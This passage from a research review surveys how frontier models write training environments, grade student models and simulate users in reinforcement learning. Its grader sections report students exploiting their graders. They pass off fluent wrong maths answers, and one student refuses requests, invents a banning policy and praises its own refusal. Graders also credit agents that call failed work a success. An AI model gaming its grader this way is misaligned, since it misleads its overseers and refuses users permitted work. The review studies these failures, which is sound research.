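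On BFCLv3, most of the improvement is in the easier half of the test. The 8-billion-parameter student's scores in the two single-turn categories rose from about 59% each to 80% and 72%, but its multi-turn score rose only from 43.9% to 45.0%. When tasks are sorted by number of tool calls, the gains are 26.7 points on simple tasks, 15.3 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. On τ²-bench, the gain falls less steeply as tasks get harder, from 9.3 points to 4.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that performance on hard tasks depends on the student's underlying ability, which fits the cold-start problem.

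Part of the gain may also come from practice with the test's format. In both training and testing, the agent must reach every tool through the same wrapper, which has one command to list the tools and another to call them. The trained students had used this wrapper for thousands of rollouts, while the untrained ones first used it in the test. Practice probably isn't the whole explanation, because students trained on the same tasks with GPT-5 simulating the tools, presumably through the same wrapper, gained far less at the two smaller sizes.

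Training the smallest student on only 10 environments badly damaged its performance, probably because it adapted too closely to them. Performance improved substantially with 100 environments and again with 526. These continued gains suggest that a thousand environments from one model are more than a few environments under different names, since otherwise the gains should have stopped early.

Wang and colleagues looked for copies directly and found no duplicated functions between environments and almost no overlap in tool names. These checks show variety in subject matter and wording, but they don't measure what the environments share. Every one is a database of records with a user who is already logged in, and none trains the agent to refuse a request. The lack of refusal training may have made the 8-billion-parameter student worse at recognising when no available tool fits a request, as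 its score on that part of BFCLv3 fell from 76.4% to 70.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to a penalty in their reward that always favoured calling a tool.

### Bugs, and a rival built from existing tasks

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 inspected 100 of the environments. GPT-5.1 found at least one bug in 74% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83%. Of the bugs the researchers examined, 44% were failures to handle unusual inputs, such as a missing value, and 14% were operations that the database's rules forbid. Many of the bugs affect only a few tools, and only about 4% of training rollouts ran into an environment error.

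A check that accepts bad work is a more serious fault than an impossible task, because it trains the student model to do bad work, while an impossible task mostly wastes compute.

In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) built environments from existing collections of tasks written for other training projects. A model inferred what kind of software each task belonged to, planned that software's data, rules and tools, and wrote the code. To test each environment, one model sent it valid and invalid requests without seeing the code, while another read the code and judged whether each response was right. After 100 rounds, the researchers discarded environments that passed less than 85% of the time, leaving 191.

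For each one, a model invented starting data and a difficult task that fitted it. It broke the task into a list of conditions and wrote a short function to check each condition at the end. The reward is the share of checks that pass. For Mei Davis's order, one check might test whether the bottle was returned and another whether the refund went to her credit card. A student that passes only one of them gets half the reward, so it can learn even from tasks it doesn't complete.

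GPT-4.1 and the open model Qwen3-235B did most of the writing. With GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, an environment cost $1.02, including 77 cents for testing, and a task with its data and checks cost about 6 cents. At those rates, the full set of 191 environments and about 7,000 tasks would cost about $640.

The two groups disagree about EnvScaler's quality. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the inspecting models judged 47% to 57% of EnvScaler's tasks impossible to complete, about four times the rate in their own environments. Song and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate EnvScaler's environments and report high marks. Both could be right, since Song and colleagues asked whether the tools work as described, while Wang and colleagues asked whether the tasks can be done with them. A pipeline that designs the database around the tasks should produce fewer impossible tasks.

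Yet EnvScaler's students did better on τ²-bench. Its 8-billion-parameter student scored 39.4%, against 33.5% for the one trained in Agent World Model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the tasks EnvScaler started from overlap with the benchmark. Song and colleagues have some evidence against that kind of explanation, though from a different benchmark, where training on the half of their environments most similar to the test helped about as much as training on the least similar half. EnvScaler's students may also have done better because they were trained with a simulated customer, which Agent World Model leaves out, or because they were trained to imitate about 9,000 trajectories from another Qwen model before RL.

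Song and colleagues did train students without that copying. On the multi-turn part of BFCLv3, an 8-billion-parameter student rose from 28.9% to 37.6% with RL alone, 37.0% with copying alone, and 41.9% with copying followed by RL. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, RL alone added only 2.4 points on the same test and less than one point on each of the other two tests, so a good supply of tasks is of little use to a student too weak to succeed at them.

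Other systems try to guarantee that a task is possible by starting from its solution. AgentScaler and AutoForge choose a sequence of tool calls, then have a model describe a task that the sequence would complete. Song and colleagues object that the resulting tasks are often poor and may have other valid solutions. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes AutoWebWorld, a stricter approach for websites that defines every state a site can be in so that a program can list and verify the possible paths through it.

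### Breaking software that already works

Public code repositories provide many ready-made environments for coding agents. They contain real software, often with human-written tests, so a task writer only has to break part of the code for the agent to fix.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, did this with 128 Python repositories. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out how to install each one and run its tests, at an average cost of 72 cents, and one of the researchers spent about 18 hours reviewing the results. They then created bugs in several ways:

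- A language model, mainly OpenAI's o3-mini, edited a working function to put a subtle error in it.
- The model saw only a function's name, inputs and description, and tried in good faith to write it again. Any mistakes became the bug.
- The model undid a change that a human developer had once made to the code.
- A simple program removed a loop, swapped the branches of a condition or changed an operator, with no language model involved.

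They also combined several bugs into one task. In every case, they kept a bug only if it made at least one previously passing test fail. A language model then wrote a bug report in the style of a user's complaint. The student has to make the tests pass again, which is possible because the original code passed them.

The method produced 50,137 tasks for $1,360, with $1,000 spent on creating bugs, $160 on installation and $200 on writing reports. The $200 covers reports for only about 10,000 bugs. Writing the rest at the stated 2.5 cents each would bring the total to roughly $2,400, still less than five cents per task. Yang and colleagues estimate that the 11 tasks in SWE-bench from the web framework Flask took 38 hours of human work, whereas their method produced 267 from the same repository in 47 minutes, with ten minutes of human effort.

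Their main result comes from behavior cloning. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet solve the tasks and trained a 32-billion-parameter student model on 5,016 of Claude's successful trajectories, which raised the student's score on SWE-bench Verified by 33.4 points to 40.2%. This shows that the tasks are good enough for collecting useful demonstrations. They didn't try RL, so the experiment doesn't show how well a student would learn from its own attempts at the tasks.

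In a smaller comparison, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on the same number of trajectories for each kind of bug. It scored 9.2% with bugs made by undoing human changes, 8.8% with the good-faith rewrites, 8.6% with the simple program's bugs and 5.7% with the model's deliberate errors, each with a margin of about 1.5 to 2 points. The simple program's bugs, which cost nothing, were about as useful as the best ones a model wrote, and asking a model outright for a bug worked worst. Reports written by a model worked as well as the original human ones. In this setting, having a frontier model help create the bugs seems to have added very little. That may not carry over to RL, where the student has no demonstration to follow and the difficulty of the task matters more.

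Variety mattered here as well. With the number of trajectories held constant, student models did better when the tasks came from more repositories, and each doubling of the number of repositories improved results by a roughly similar amount. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) goes further, drawing tasks from 5,200 real repositories.

### Matching the difficulty to the student

All these pipelines write their tasks without taking the student's performance into account. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first measures how often the student succeeds at an existing command-line task, then changes the task based on that success rate.

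A model can make the task harder, make it easier or vary it at the same level. It can also either stay with the same skills or move to neighbouring ones, which gives six options. For each option, the method predicts a new success rate:

p_new = p + Δ · γ

Here p is the current success rate, and the result can't go below 0 or above 1. Δ is −0.25 for a harder task, +0.25 for an easier one and 0 for a variation. γ is 1 if the skills stay the same and 0.65 if they change. The option then gets a score that is highest when the predicted rate is one half:

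score = exp(−(p_new − 0.5)² / 0.08)

One of their tasks, a script that processes log files, had a success rate of 0.747. Making it harder with the same skills gives a predicted rate of 0.497 and a score of 0.9999. Making it harder with new skills gives 0.915, a variation gives 0.47 and making it easier gives about 0.05 with the same skills or 0.12 with new ones. The method therefore chose the first option, and a model rewrote the task to include awkward filenames, nested folders and protection against two copies of the script running at once. (Wu and colleagues pass the choice to an optimisation program, but with six options per task it largely comes down to taking the best score.)

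A success rate of one half suits GRPO because, with the eight rollouts per task that Wu and colleagues used, 99% of groups will contain both successes and failures. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of 2–3%, at which only 15% to 22% of groups would be mixed, so such tasks need much larger groups. But a hard task stays useful for longer as the student improves.

The method can also fix tasks that are far too hard. One task required the agent to install a monitoring service, route its logs, rotate the files and report failures, and the student never succeeded. The new version provided a fixed set of log files and required only the analysis.

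After rewriting the instructions, data, tests and software together, the model also has to supply a solution that passes the new tests. Each of the four methods that Wu and colleagues compared produced 100 such environments, on which they trained a 35-billion Qwen model:

| Training tasks | tb-core (%) | tb-2.0 (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 23.0 | 73.4 |
| Close variations of each task | 43.2 | 24.1 | 74.6 |
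| Related tasks in the same field | 45.6 | 27.3 | 75.2 |
| Harder or broader versions | 46.8 | 25.6 | 75.8 |
| Chosen to suit the student | 49.2 | 29.4 | 77.1 |

The first two tests are sets of command-line tasks. A hundred new environments substantially improved results under most of the methods, and choosing the changes to suit the student added a further 1 to 2.5 points. Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so an advantage of that size could be partly luck. They also don't report how often the student solved the new tasks, so they don't show that the difficulty changed as intended. The 25-point steps in the formula are assumptions.

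The paper also doesn't name the model that rewrote the tasks, so the result can't be credited to a frontier model. The rewriting used about 2.9 million tokens, which would cost less than $90 even at the $30 per million that OpenAI charges for Sol's output.

### What the writer contributes

A frontier model seems to contribute most when there is no existing software to start from. Given the name of a booking service, GPT-5 can infer that it needs customers, time slots and cancellations, and what should happen when two people want the same slot. It can then turn this into two thousand lines of code that nearly always run after one or two attempts. People can do both, but GPT-5 can do them a thousand times for $770, which is less than people would cost.

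The model's knowledge of real software has gaps, however, and a student can't learn to handle what its practice environments leave out. Song and colleagues note that their environments have no slow connections or realistic patterns of failure, and that the model's idea of how a business works may differ from how real ones do. Agent World Model leaves out logins and permissions.

Writing sound tests is the weakest of frontier models' contributions. A pipeline can run code to see whether it crashes, but it has no equally simple way to check whether a test measures the right thing. SWE-smith largely solves this problem by using human-written tests. Wu and colleagues require a working solution, which also helps, although a model that misunderstands a task can make the same mistake in both the solution and the test.

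The frontier model that writes a task doesn't provide a successful attempt at it, and in Agent World Model the student never solved about a quarter of the tasks.

### Can a student outgrow the model that writes its tasks?

A student model trained to copy another model's recorded runs learns to act like that model, which makes it hard for the student to become much better than it. Training on tasks that a model has written appears to avoid this limit, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A model might therefore set tasks that it couldn't do itself, and a student that learned to do them would have surpassed it.

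The argument works best when the writer has information that the student lacks. To write the check for Mei Davis's order, the writer has to solve part of the task by working out which option saves her more, and by how much. But the writer can read the prices straight from the database, and so avoids what makes the task hard for an agent, which has to reach the answer through a conversation with a customer who says little, while following the store policy.

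Breaking working code gives the writer an even bigger advantage, because the original code is already the answer. The program that deletes loops at random can't fix any bug, but its tasks were still useful. In the good-faith rewrites, each task exists because o3-mini tried to write a function and got it wrong, so the student is practising on the writer's own failures, though sometimes the description was probably too vague for anyone to get it right. A better writer would make fewer mistakes and so produce fewer of these tasks.

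*SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weak model can learn to write hard tasks from a record of human mistakes. The team reversed 13,407 real bug fixes and used them to train an open model with 9 billion parameters to turn correct code into faulty code. Four coding agents fixed only 32% to 48% of its bugs, though they solved 70% to 97% of SWE-bench Verified. Without this training, the same model produced easier bugs, and the agents fixed 40% to 78% of those it made by editing code directly.

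The evidence is less clear for environments that a model invents from scratch. GPT-5.1 completed only 36.1% of the tasks that GPT-5 had written for Agent World Model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.6%. About three in ten tasks were completed by neither model. Excluding the 12% to 14% that the inspecting models judged impossible leaves perhaps 17% to 20% that seem possible but that both models failed. That suggests GPT-5 can write tasks that are too hard for models of its own class. But GPT-5 wasn't tested, GPT-5.1 sometimes ignored the instructions, and both tested models had to stop after 20 steps.

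The model writing the tasks still has to think of them, and this is the step most likely to be limited by its ability. Many of the hardest tasks in Agent World Model are hard because they are long, requiring more than ten ordinary tool calls. A model can lengthen a task or add conditions to it without understanding anything new. It would have more trouble inventing a task that requires a skill it lacks, or recognising an unfamiliar solution as good. When tasks are built from real code, the developers who wrote the software and introduced its bugs have already done much of this thinking.

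There is also a trade-off between difficulty and reliability. Wu and colleagues accept a task only if the model that wrote it can supply a working solution. This excludes impossible tasks, but also any that the model can't solve even though it wrote the tests. Wang and colleagues don't require a solution, so their tasks can be too hard for GPT-5, but many of them are impossible.

Song and colleagues' results come closest to showing whether a student has overtaken the model that wrote its tasks. After imitation training and RL, their 8-billion-parameter student scored 41.9% on the multi-turn part of BFCLv3, slightly above the 40.0% of GPT-4.1, which had helped write its environments. It was still far behind GPT-4.1 on the original τ-bench, at 44.8% against 57.5%, and scored 72.5% against 77.5% on their third benchmark. Unlike GPT-4.1, the student reasons at length before it answers. Its imitation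 training also used trajectories from a different model, and with RL alone it scored 37.6% on the multi-turn part of BFCLv3 and stayed below GPT-4.1 on all three benchmarks.

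## Frontier models as graders

Code can confirm that the shop's database records the right refund, but it can't easily tell whether an agent explained the choice clearly or whether a research report left out the most important study. A developer can have a language model grade the student's attempts at such work. Lambert thinks these graders are too messy and too expensive to help much. Published experiments provide evidence on both complaints, although most of them train small student models to answer questions rather than to act.

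### From a rubric to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the basic method. For each question, one model writes a rubric and gives each criterion a weight. A second model, the grader, reads the student's answer and decides which criteria it meets. The reward is the weighted share:

r = Σ w_j · c_j / Σ w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w_j is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

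One question describes a 65 kg patient with severely acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A standard formula yields 780 units, but correcting the whole deficit quickly is risky, and the reference answer recommends about 150. The rubric lists both the formula and the safe dose as essential, so a student that only applies the formula loses marks.

Suppose Mei Davis's order also had a rubric, with three essential criteria: the agent returns the bottle with the refund going to her credit card, tells her both amounts, and waits for her to say yes. Identifying her first is an important criterion, and keeping messages short is an optional one. The weights add up to 4.0. The table compares this rubric with the original code check for four invented rollouts, all of which identify her and keep their messages short.

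| What the agent did | Rubric reward | Advantage | Code reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met every criterion | 1.00 | +1.34 | 1 | +1 |
| Returned the bottle without waiting for a yes | 0.75 | +0.45 | 1 | +1 |
| Waited for a yes, but returned the wrong item and gave no amounts | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0 | −1 |
| Exchanged the chair at once and gave no amounts | 0.25 | −1.34 | 0 | −1 |

The rubric scores the first two rollouts differently, although the code gives them the same score. But the rollout in which the agent acted without consent still gets a positive advantage, because its score is above the group's average. Training therefore makes acting without consent more likely, even though the grader caught the fault. A developer who cares about consent would have to withhold the whole reward when consent is missing.

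Gunjal and colleagues also had the grader read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall. In their main experiments, GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics, usually with a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini graded 16 answers per question from a 7-billion-parameter student model. They compared several kinds of training on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors.

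| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4 |
| RL, one overall score without a rubric | 23.9 |
| RL, score by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| RL, model's rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| RL, human-written rubric | 34.8 |
| RL, model's rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9 |

The model's rubrics did about as well as the human-written ones, as long as the model was given a good answer to refer to while writing them. The exact weights seem to matter little. In a related test, rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for rubrics with them.

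GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, so some of the gain may reflect that model's biases. The student models also improved on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where such biases shouldn't matter, but the relative gain over scoring without a rubric was at most 7%.

### What the grader gets to see

The evidence of an agent's work is the transcript of what it wrote and received, and the changed database. A grader that reads only the transcript has to infer from it whether the job was done. Code that compares the database before and after the rollout shows the result but not how the agent reached it. For Agent World Model, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 both kinds of evidence, then trained more students using each kind alone. The table also includes the untrained students' scores, and all scores are in percent.

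| Student | Test | Untrained | Transcript only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | BFCLv3 | 54.9 | 51.9 | 55.7 | 64.5 |
| | τ²-bench | 15.8 | 15.7 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| | MCP-Universe | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| 8 billion | BFCLv3 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| | τ²-bench | 26.4 | 26.4 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| | MCP-Universe | 6.7 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| 14 billion | BFCLv3 | 61.3 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 70.2 |
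| | τ²-bench | 36.7 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |
| | MCP-Universe | 8.4 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 |

Using both code and the transcript as evidence gave the best result in every case except one tie. With either alone, the largest student did worse on τ²-bench than before training. Wang and colleagues write that code alone beats the transcript alone, but this holds in only three of their nine comparisons. They report no repeated training runs, and the largest student trained for only 32 steps, so the smaller differences may be noise. The advantage of combining the two is more convincing because it appears at every student size.

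Two of their cases show how the transcript and the database check can correct each other. In one, the agent asked the software to create a routine, but the database did not appear to change. Code alone would have recorded a failure, but the transcript showed that the request had succeeded. In the other, a tool error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to the wrong one. The transcript looked fine because every later call succeeded, and only the database check exposed the mistake.

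A transcript also contains the agent's own account of its work. According to *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), graders tend to pass failed attempts that the agent describes as successes. The paper tests a remedy that rewrites the rubric using a small set of transcripts with known outcomes, without changing the grader. This could help where code can't check the result, though someone still has to determine the outcomes for that small set.

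The kind of verifier may affect how a student model works as well as how it scores. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares two RL runs with the same starting model and training method. The student learned to make fewer tool calls and finish sooner on tasks with a language model as verifier, but learned to make more calls on another set of tasks. The tasks themselves differed, so the verifier may not be the cause.

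### Counting the verdicts

GPT-5 gave at most 98,304 verdicts in the Agent World Model run, which had 96 steps with 64 tasks per step and 16 rollouts per task. The verdicts cost about $173 in total, or less than a fifth of a cent each.

The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would have been enough to grade this run one and a half times, if all of them had been verdicts. That many verdicts is enough to noticeably improve a small agent, so Lambert's view that the exchanges would contribute little holds only for large runs.

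Three things limit what DeepSeek could have done with the 150,000 exchanges. Anthropic says DeepSeek also used Claude for purposes other than grading. Grading with a rubric can take several exchanges per rollout. Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so a developer who sent each criterion separately would have used all 150,000 exchanges on 20,000 rollouts. The student models in Agent World Model are also much smaller than DeepSeek's models.

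The price is low because the rollouts were short, at most 20 turns, and the grader was fairly cheap. At the prices Thompson gives for OpenAI's Sol, the same number of 500-token verdicts would cost about $11,300 with 20,000-token rollouts and about $50,600 with 100,000-token rollouts. The larger sum would strain many university groups' budgets, but it is small compared with the cost of a commercial training run.

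The exchanges would have produced far more verdicts if DeepSeek had used them to train its own grader. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small graders on a similar number of examples, about 164,000, scored by a larger model. Those graders then scored student models for up to 1,200 steps, which takes more than a million verdicts. No public evidence shows that DeepSeek did this with Claude.

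### An open research agent with closed graders

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained a student with 8 billion parameters to research questions on the web and write long reports with citations. It used three closed models. GPT-5 wrote the trajectories for the cold start, of which 16,000 passed the filters. GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics, and GPT-4.1-mini scored each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion.

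A model that writes a rubric from memory may not know what a good report should contain. Shao and colleagues therefore searched the web for each question before training and gave GPT-4.1 the results to use in writing the rubrics. In a short comparison of 500 steps, students trained with these rubrics averaged 56.7 on four report-writing tests. Students trained with rubrics written from memory averaged 55.6, and those trained with one general rubric for every question averaged 54.8, barely above the starting score of 54.7.

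During training, GPT-4.1 also reads several of the student's attempts at the same question and adds criteria that tell them apart. Some reward a useful fact that appears in one attempt but not in the existing rubric. Others penalise tricks, such as copying source text word for word to make the citations look accurate. The system then drops any criterion on which all the attempts score the same and keeps those whose scores vary most, which suits GRPO because it learns only from differences within a group. Without the added criteria, the average score was up to 2 points lower, and the gap grew as training went on.

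With search tools but no training, the student averaged 31.9 on the four tests. Copying GPT-5's trajectories in the cold start raised its average to 53.9, and RL with graders raised it to 65.6. The final RL run took 27,000 GPU-hours. GPT-5 itself averaged 51.3 with the student's search tools and 65.8 with OpenAI's own search, though some of GPT-5's scores come from samples of 100 questions.

With the same tools, the student outperformed the model whose trajectories it had learned to imitate. Shao and colleagues add that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini do poorly at this kind of research. As graders, they could still recognise parts of a good report, helped by search results and by having several attempts to compare.

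### How students fool their graders

Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how far students exploit a grader's errors on school maths problems, where the true answers are known. The graders saw only the problem and the student's solution. For a student with half a billion parameters, 150 steps of training against three graders from the Qwen2.5 family gave these results:

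| Grader's parameters | Answers the grader accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The larger graders were harder to fool, but the student didn't learn to solve more problems with any of them. Rewards based on the true answers didn't clearly help this student either, so something other than the grader may explain the lack of improvement under the largest one. A student three times the size improved by about 5 points when rewards were based on the true answers, but showed no clear improvement with any grader.

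The fooled graders mostly passed fluent solutions with an error in them. In one example, the student worked out correctly how many pictures three people had drawn, then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter grader accepted it. Size only partly explained how often students fooled a grader, since the rate varied widely among graders of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families.

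An April 2026 study had much better results with almost the same kind of reward. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask the grader whether the student's reasoning is right and let it answer with one word. They don't use the word itself. They compare the probabilities the grader assigned to "Yes" and "No":

r = σ((log p(Yes) − log p(No)) / T), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

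With the temperature T set to 1, a grader that assigns 80% probability to "Yes" and 20% to "No" produces a reward of 0.8. Another answer might get 0.6, so the student can learn from the difference between two answers that would both have received a plain "Yes". A cut-off sets low scores to 0. The method takes little compute because the grader writes only one token.

Shen and colleagues found that, with a strong grader, students trained on this reward did about as well as students trained on true answers, and better once more unlabelled problems were added. Combining the reward with true answers on other problems worked best. Students with under a billion parameters then scored 5 to 10 points higher than with true answers alone, and a student with 6.7 billion parameters scored about 1.5 points higher.

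Several differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement. Shen and colleagues' method penalises the student for drifting far from its starting point, while Haosen Wang used no such penalty. Shen and colleagues also say that the true answers stabilise training, which makes sense because a student can't earn rewards based on them with a persuasive wrong answer.

The method works only with a grader whose developer provides token probabilities. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) could get them for GPT-4o-mini but not for Gemini.

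A student model has more room to exploit its grader in open-ended writing than in maths. To study this, Liu, Yu and colleagues, from Meta and Yale, used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b as the standard of good judgement. They trained smaller graders to predict its scores, from 0 to 9, and used those graders to train three students. They could then check whether a student's writing scored well only with its own grader or also with gpt-oss-120b.

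Some graders gave a score immediately. Students trained with these graders eventually got close to 9 from their own grader, while their scores from the standard fell. Larger graders delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Other graders reasoned before scoring, and their students' scores from the standard also rose, slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then faster.

The researchers inspected 100 answers from a student based on Llama 3.1 and found out why it scored highly. It consistently refused the user's request, marked its response as finished, invented a policy that banned the request, and added a note praising the refusal. The standard model still gave high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn it about this trick.

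The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a closed model. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a common benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the student's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. Another student, trained with a grader that compared answers in pairs, scored close to OpenAI's o3 on both parts of the benchmark. A developer who looked only at these scores would have thought the training was a great success.

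Graders that agreed more closely with the standard model weren't reliably safer to train with. Adding rubrics written by the standard model raised a fine-tuned grader's agreement score from 87.8 to 89.7, but models trained with that grader still showed ordinary reward hacking. So did models trained with reasoning graders that had learned from scores alone. The models that scored well with the standard model were trained with graders that had also learned from its written reasoning. A closed model's scores therefore seem less useful for training a grader when they come without reasoning, although even the best graders in this study ended up rewarding a trick.

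Training with a model as the grader can also make answers too long. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained a student with gpt-oss-120b as the grader, 97% of its answers hit the 4,000-character limit, up from 4% before training. With another grader, GPT-4o-mini, a length penalty largely fixed the problem. It cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the student's score rose slightly.

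In agent tasks, checking the database should limit some of these tricks. If the agent refuses to process the return of Mei Davis's bottle, the database will show no return, however well the agent justifies the refusal. The grader is easier to fool on the parts of a task that no code checks, such as the quality of an explanation.

### Whether a stronger grader trains a better student

Tests of graders in isolation give some support to CNAS's argument that hard tasks need a very capable grader. *RubricEval* (2026) measures how often a model correctly decides whether an answer meets a single criterion. GPT-4o scores 84% on the easy cases and 56% on the hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. The stronger gpt-oss-120b scores only about 14 points lower on the hard cases than on the easy ones.

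Most experiments that train a student show a weaker relationship. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not clearly better than an open 32-billion-parameter grader. In *EvoLM* (2026), where a model trains on rubrics that it writes itself, a 1.7-billion-parameter grader produced the best student, at 69.3%, ahead of graders with up to 32 billion parameters. One explanation in the paper is that large graders compensate for vague criteria, so training does less to push the model towards precise ones. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that a specially trained 1.7-billion-parameter grader produced a better student than a larger model that wrote out its verdicts.

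The choice of grader can still matter. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained the same student with each of five graders, using the same rubrics. The student's HealthBench score rose from 25.7% to between 29.6% and 33.9%, so the best grader produced about twice the gain of the worst. Using two graders together raised the score to 36.4%. The two-grader method gives more weight to the more confident grader and sets a rollout's advantage to zero when the two strongly disagree.

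How a developer asks for the verdict can matter as much as the grader's size. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained two small students with graders of 3 and 20 billion parameters. When the graders wrote a critique before the verdict, the larger one produced the better student in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. When they gave the verdict first, the larger one produced the better student in only three of eight comparisons and tied in one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak grader's mistaken critique can lead it to a wrong verdict.

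Writing a rubric may require more knowledge than applying one, but the gains from using a stronger model to write it also seem modest. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, rubrics written by GPT-4o without reference answers led to a HealthBench score of 34.2%, compared with 31.9% for rubrics from an open model with 7 billion parameters. Giving o3-mini the reference answers raised the score achieved with its rubrics from 32.4% to 35.9%, a larger difference than the one between GPT-4o and the open model.

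All these experiments involve single answers to questions. The nearest test on an agent comes from Shao and colleagues, who replaced both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini with Qwen3-8B, the model their student started from. After 1,000 steps the student averaged 58.3, against 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before RL. The student still made more than three-quarters of the gain with the weaker model, even though Qwen3-8B was given only the final reports when writing rubrics, because the full transcripts were too long for it. The experiment changed the rubric writer and the grader together, so it can't show which change caused the 1.3-point drop.

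DR Tulu's student model makes at most ten tool calls and writes a report that the grader can read in full. We found no controlled test of grader strength on long agent tasks, where CNAS expects a strong grader to help most.

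## Frontier models as simulated users and simulated tools

A grader reads a rollout after it has ended, but an agent that serves customers needs someone to talk to during the rollout. Developers therefore have a language model play the customer, and some have one simulate the software as well. Recorded conversations don't contain answers to questions the original agent never asked. Real people could answer them, but not often enough for reinforcement learning. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used about 33,000 conversations to train each student on just 165 tasks.

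### What the simulated customer knows

The simulator works from a private brief. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Evolving Synthetic Data to Verifiable-Reward RL*, print one for an airline customer named Mei Thomas, a Gold member with five reservations, two travel certificates, a gift card and a Mastercard. She wants to cancel one trip, book another and get compensation for a third. The simulator must falsely claim that the airline cancelled the flight on the third trip and that "supervisor Sarah approved $200 compensation". If the agent challenges this, the simulator should add that Mei had to rebook.

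The agent sees none of this, so it has to ask for the facts it needs and check the user's claims against the database. If the simulator reveals everything in its first message, the agent doesn't get that practice. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) orders existing simulators from those that play cooperative customers to those that play vague and emotional ones. One project it describes automatically rewrites precise requests into vague ones, and the agent learns to ask clarifying questions only when it needs to.

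The reward still usually comes from fixed rules or code. But in one of the eight training environments in *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the student tries to persuade a simulated user, and success depends on whether the user's attitude changes. The simulator is therefore also the grader, and the student can learn to exploit its errors.

### When the customer holds the phone

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the customer in its telecom tasks her own tools, because users in earlier benchmarks only supplied information. The agent can look up and change the customer's account, but only the customer can operate her phone.

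Suppose a traveller complains that her mobile data has stopped working. The agent looks up her line and finds that it is active and allows roaming, so the fault is probably on the phone. It asks her to read out the status bar. The simulator calls its own tool, which returns the phone's state, and tells the agent that airplane mode is on. The agent asks her to turn it off. The simulator calls another tool, which changes the phone's state, and reports that she has a signal but still no data. The agent then moves on to the next likely cause, such as the phone's own roaming setting.

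The tools keep the simulator from inventing the phone's condition, but it can still use the wrong tool. Gao and colleagues show a rollout in which an open model playing the customer ignored the agent's instruction and tried irrelevant tools until the task failed. The agent got a reward of 0, although it had done nothing wrong.

GRPO can turn a single mistake like this into a strong training signal. Suppose the student acts correctly in four rollouts, but the customer's mistake makes the last one fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, which give the first three rollouts an advantage of 0.58 each and the last one −1.73. Training then makes the student's correct messages in the last rollout less likely. Without the customer's mistake, all four rewards would have been 1 and the weights would not have changed.

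If such mistakes are random, they mostly add noise, which a developer can reduce by training on more rollouts at once. Systematic mistakes are worse. If the simulated customer tends to make mistakes when she has to operate the phone, the student may learn to stop asking her to, even though it can't fix many faults any other way. Mistakes can also make a task too easy. If the simulated Mei Thomas forgets to lie, the student earns its reward without checking anything.

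Tests account for only some of these errors. *MAD-OPD* (2026), which uses Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate the customer in τ²-bench, excludes conversations that crash, for example because of an error in the simulator's API. If the simulated customer presses the wrong button, the conversation doesn't crash, so the mistake still counts against the agent.

### GPT-4o as the customer

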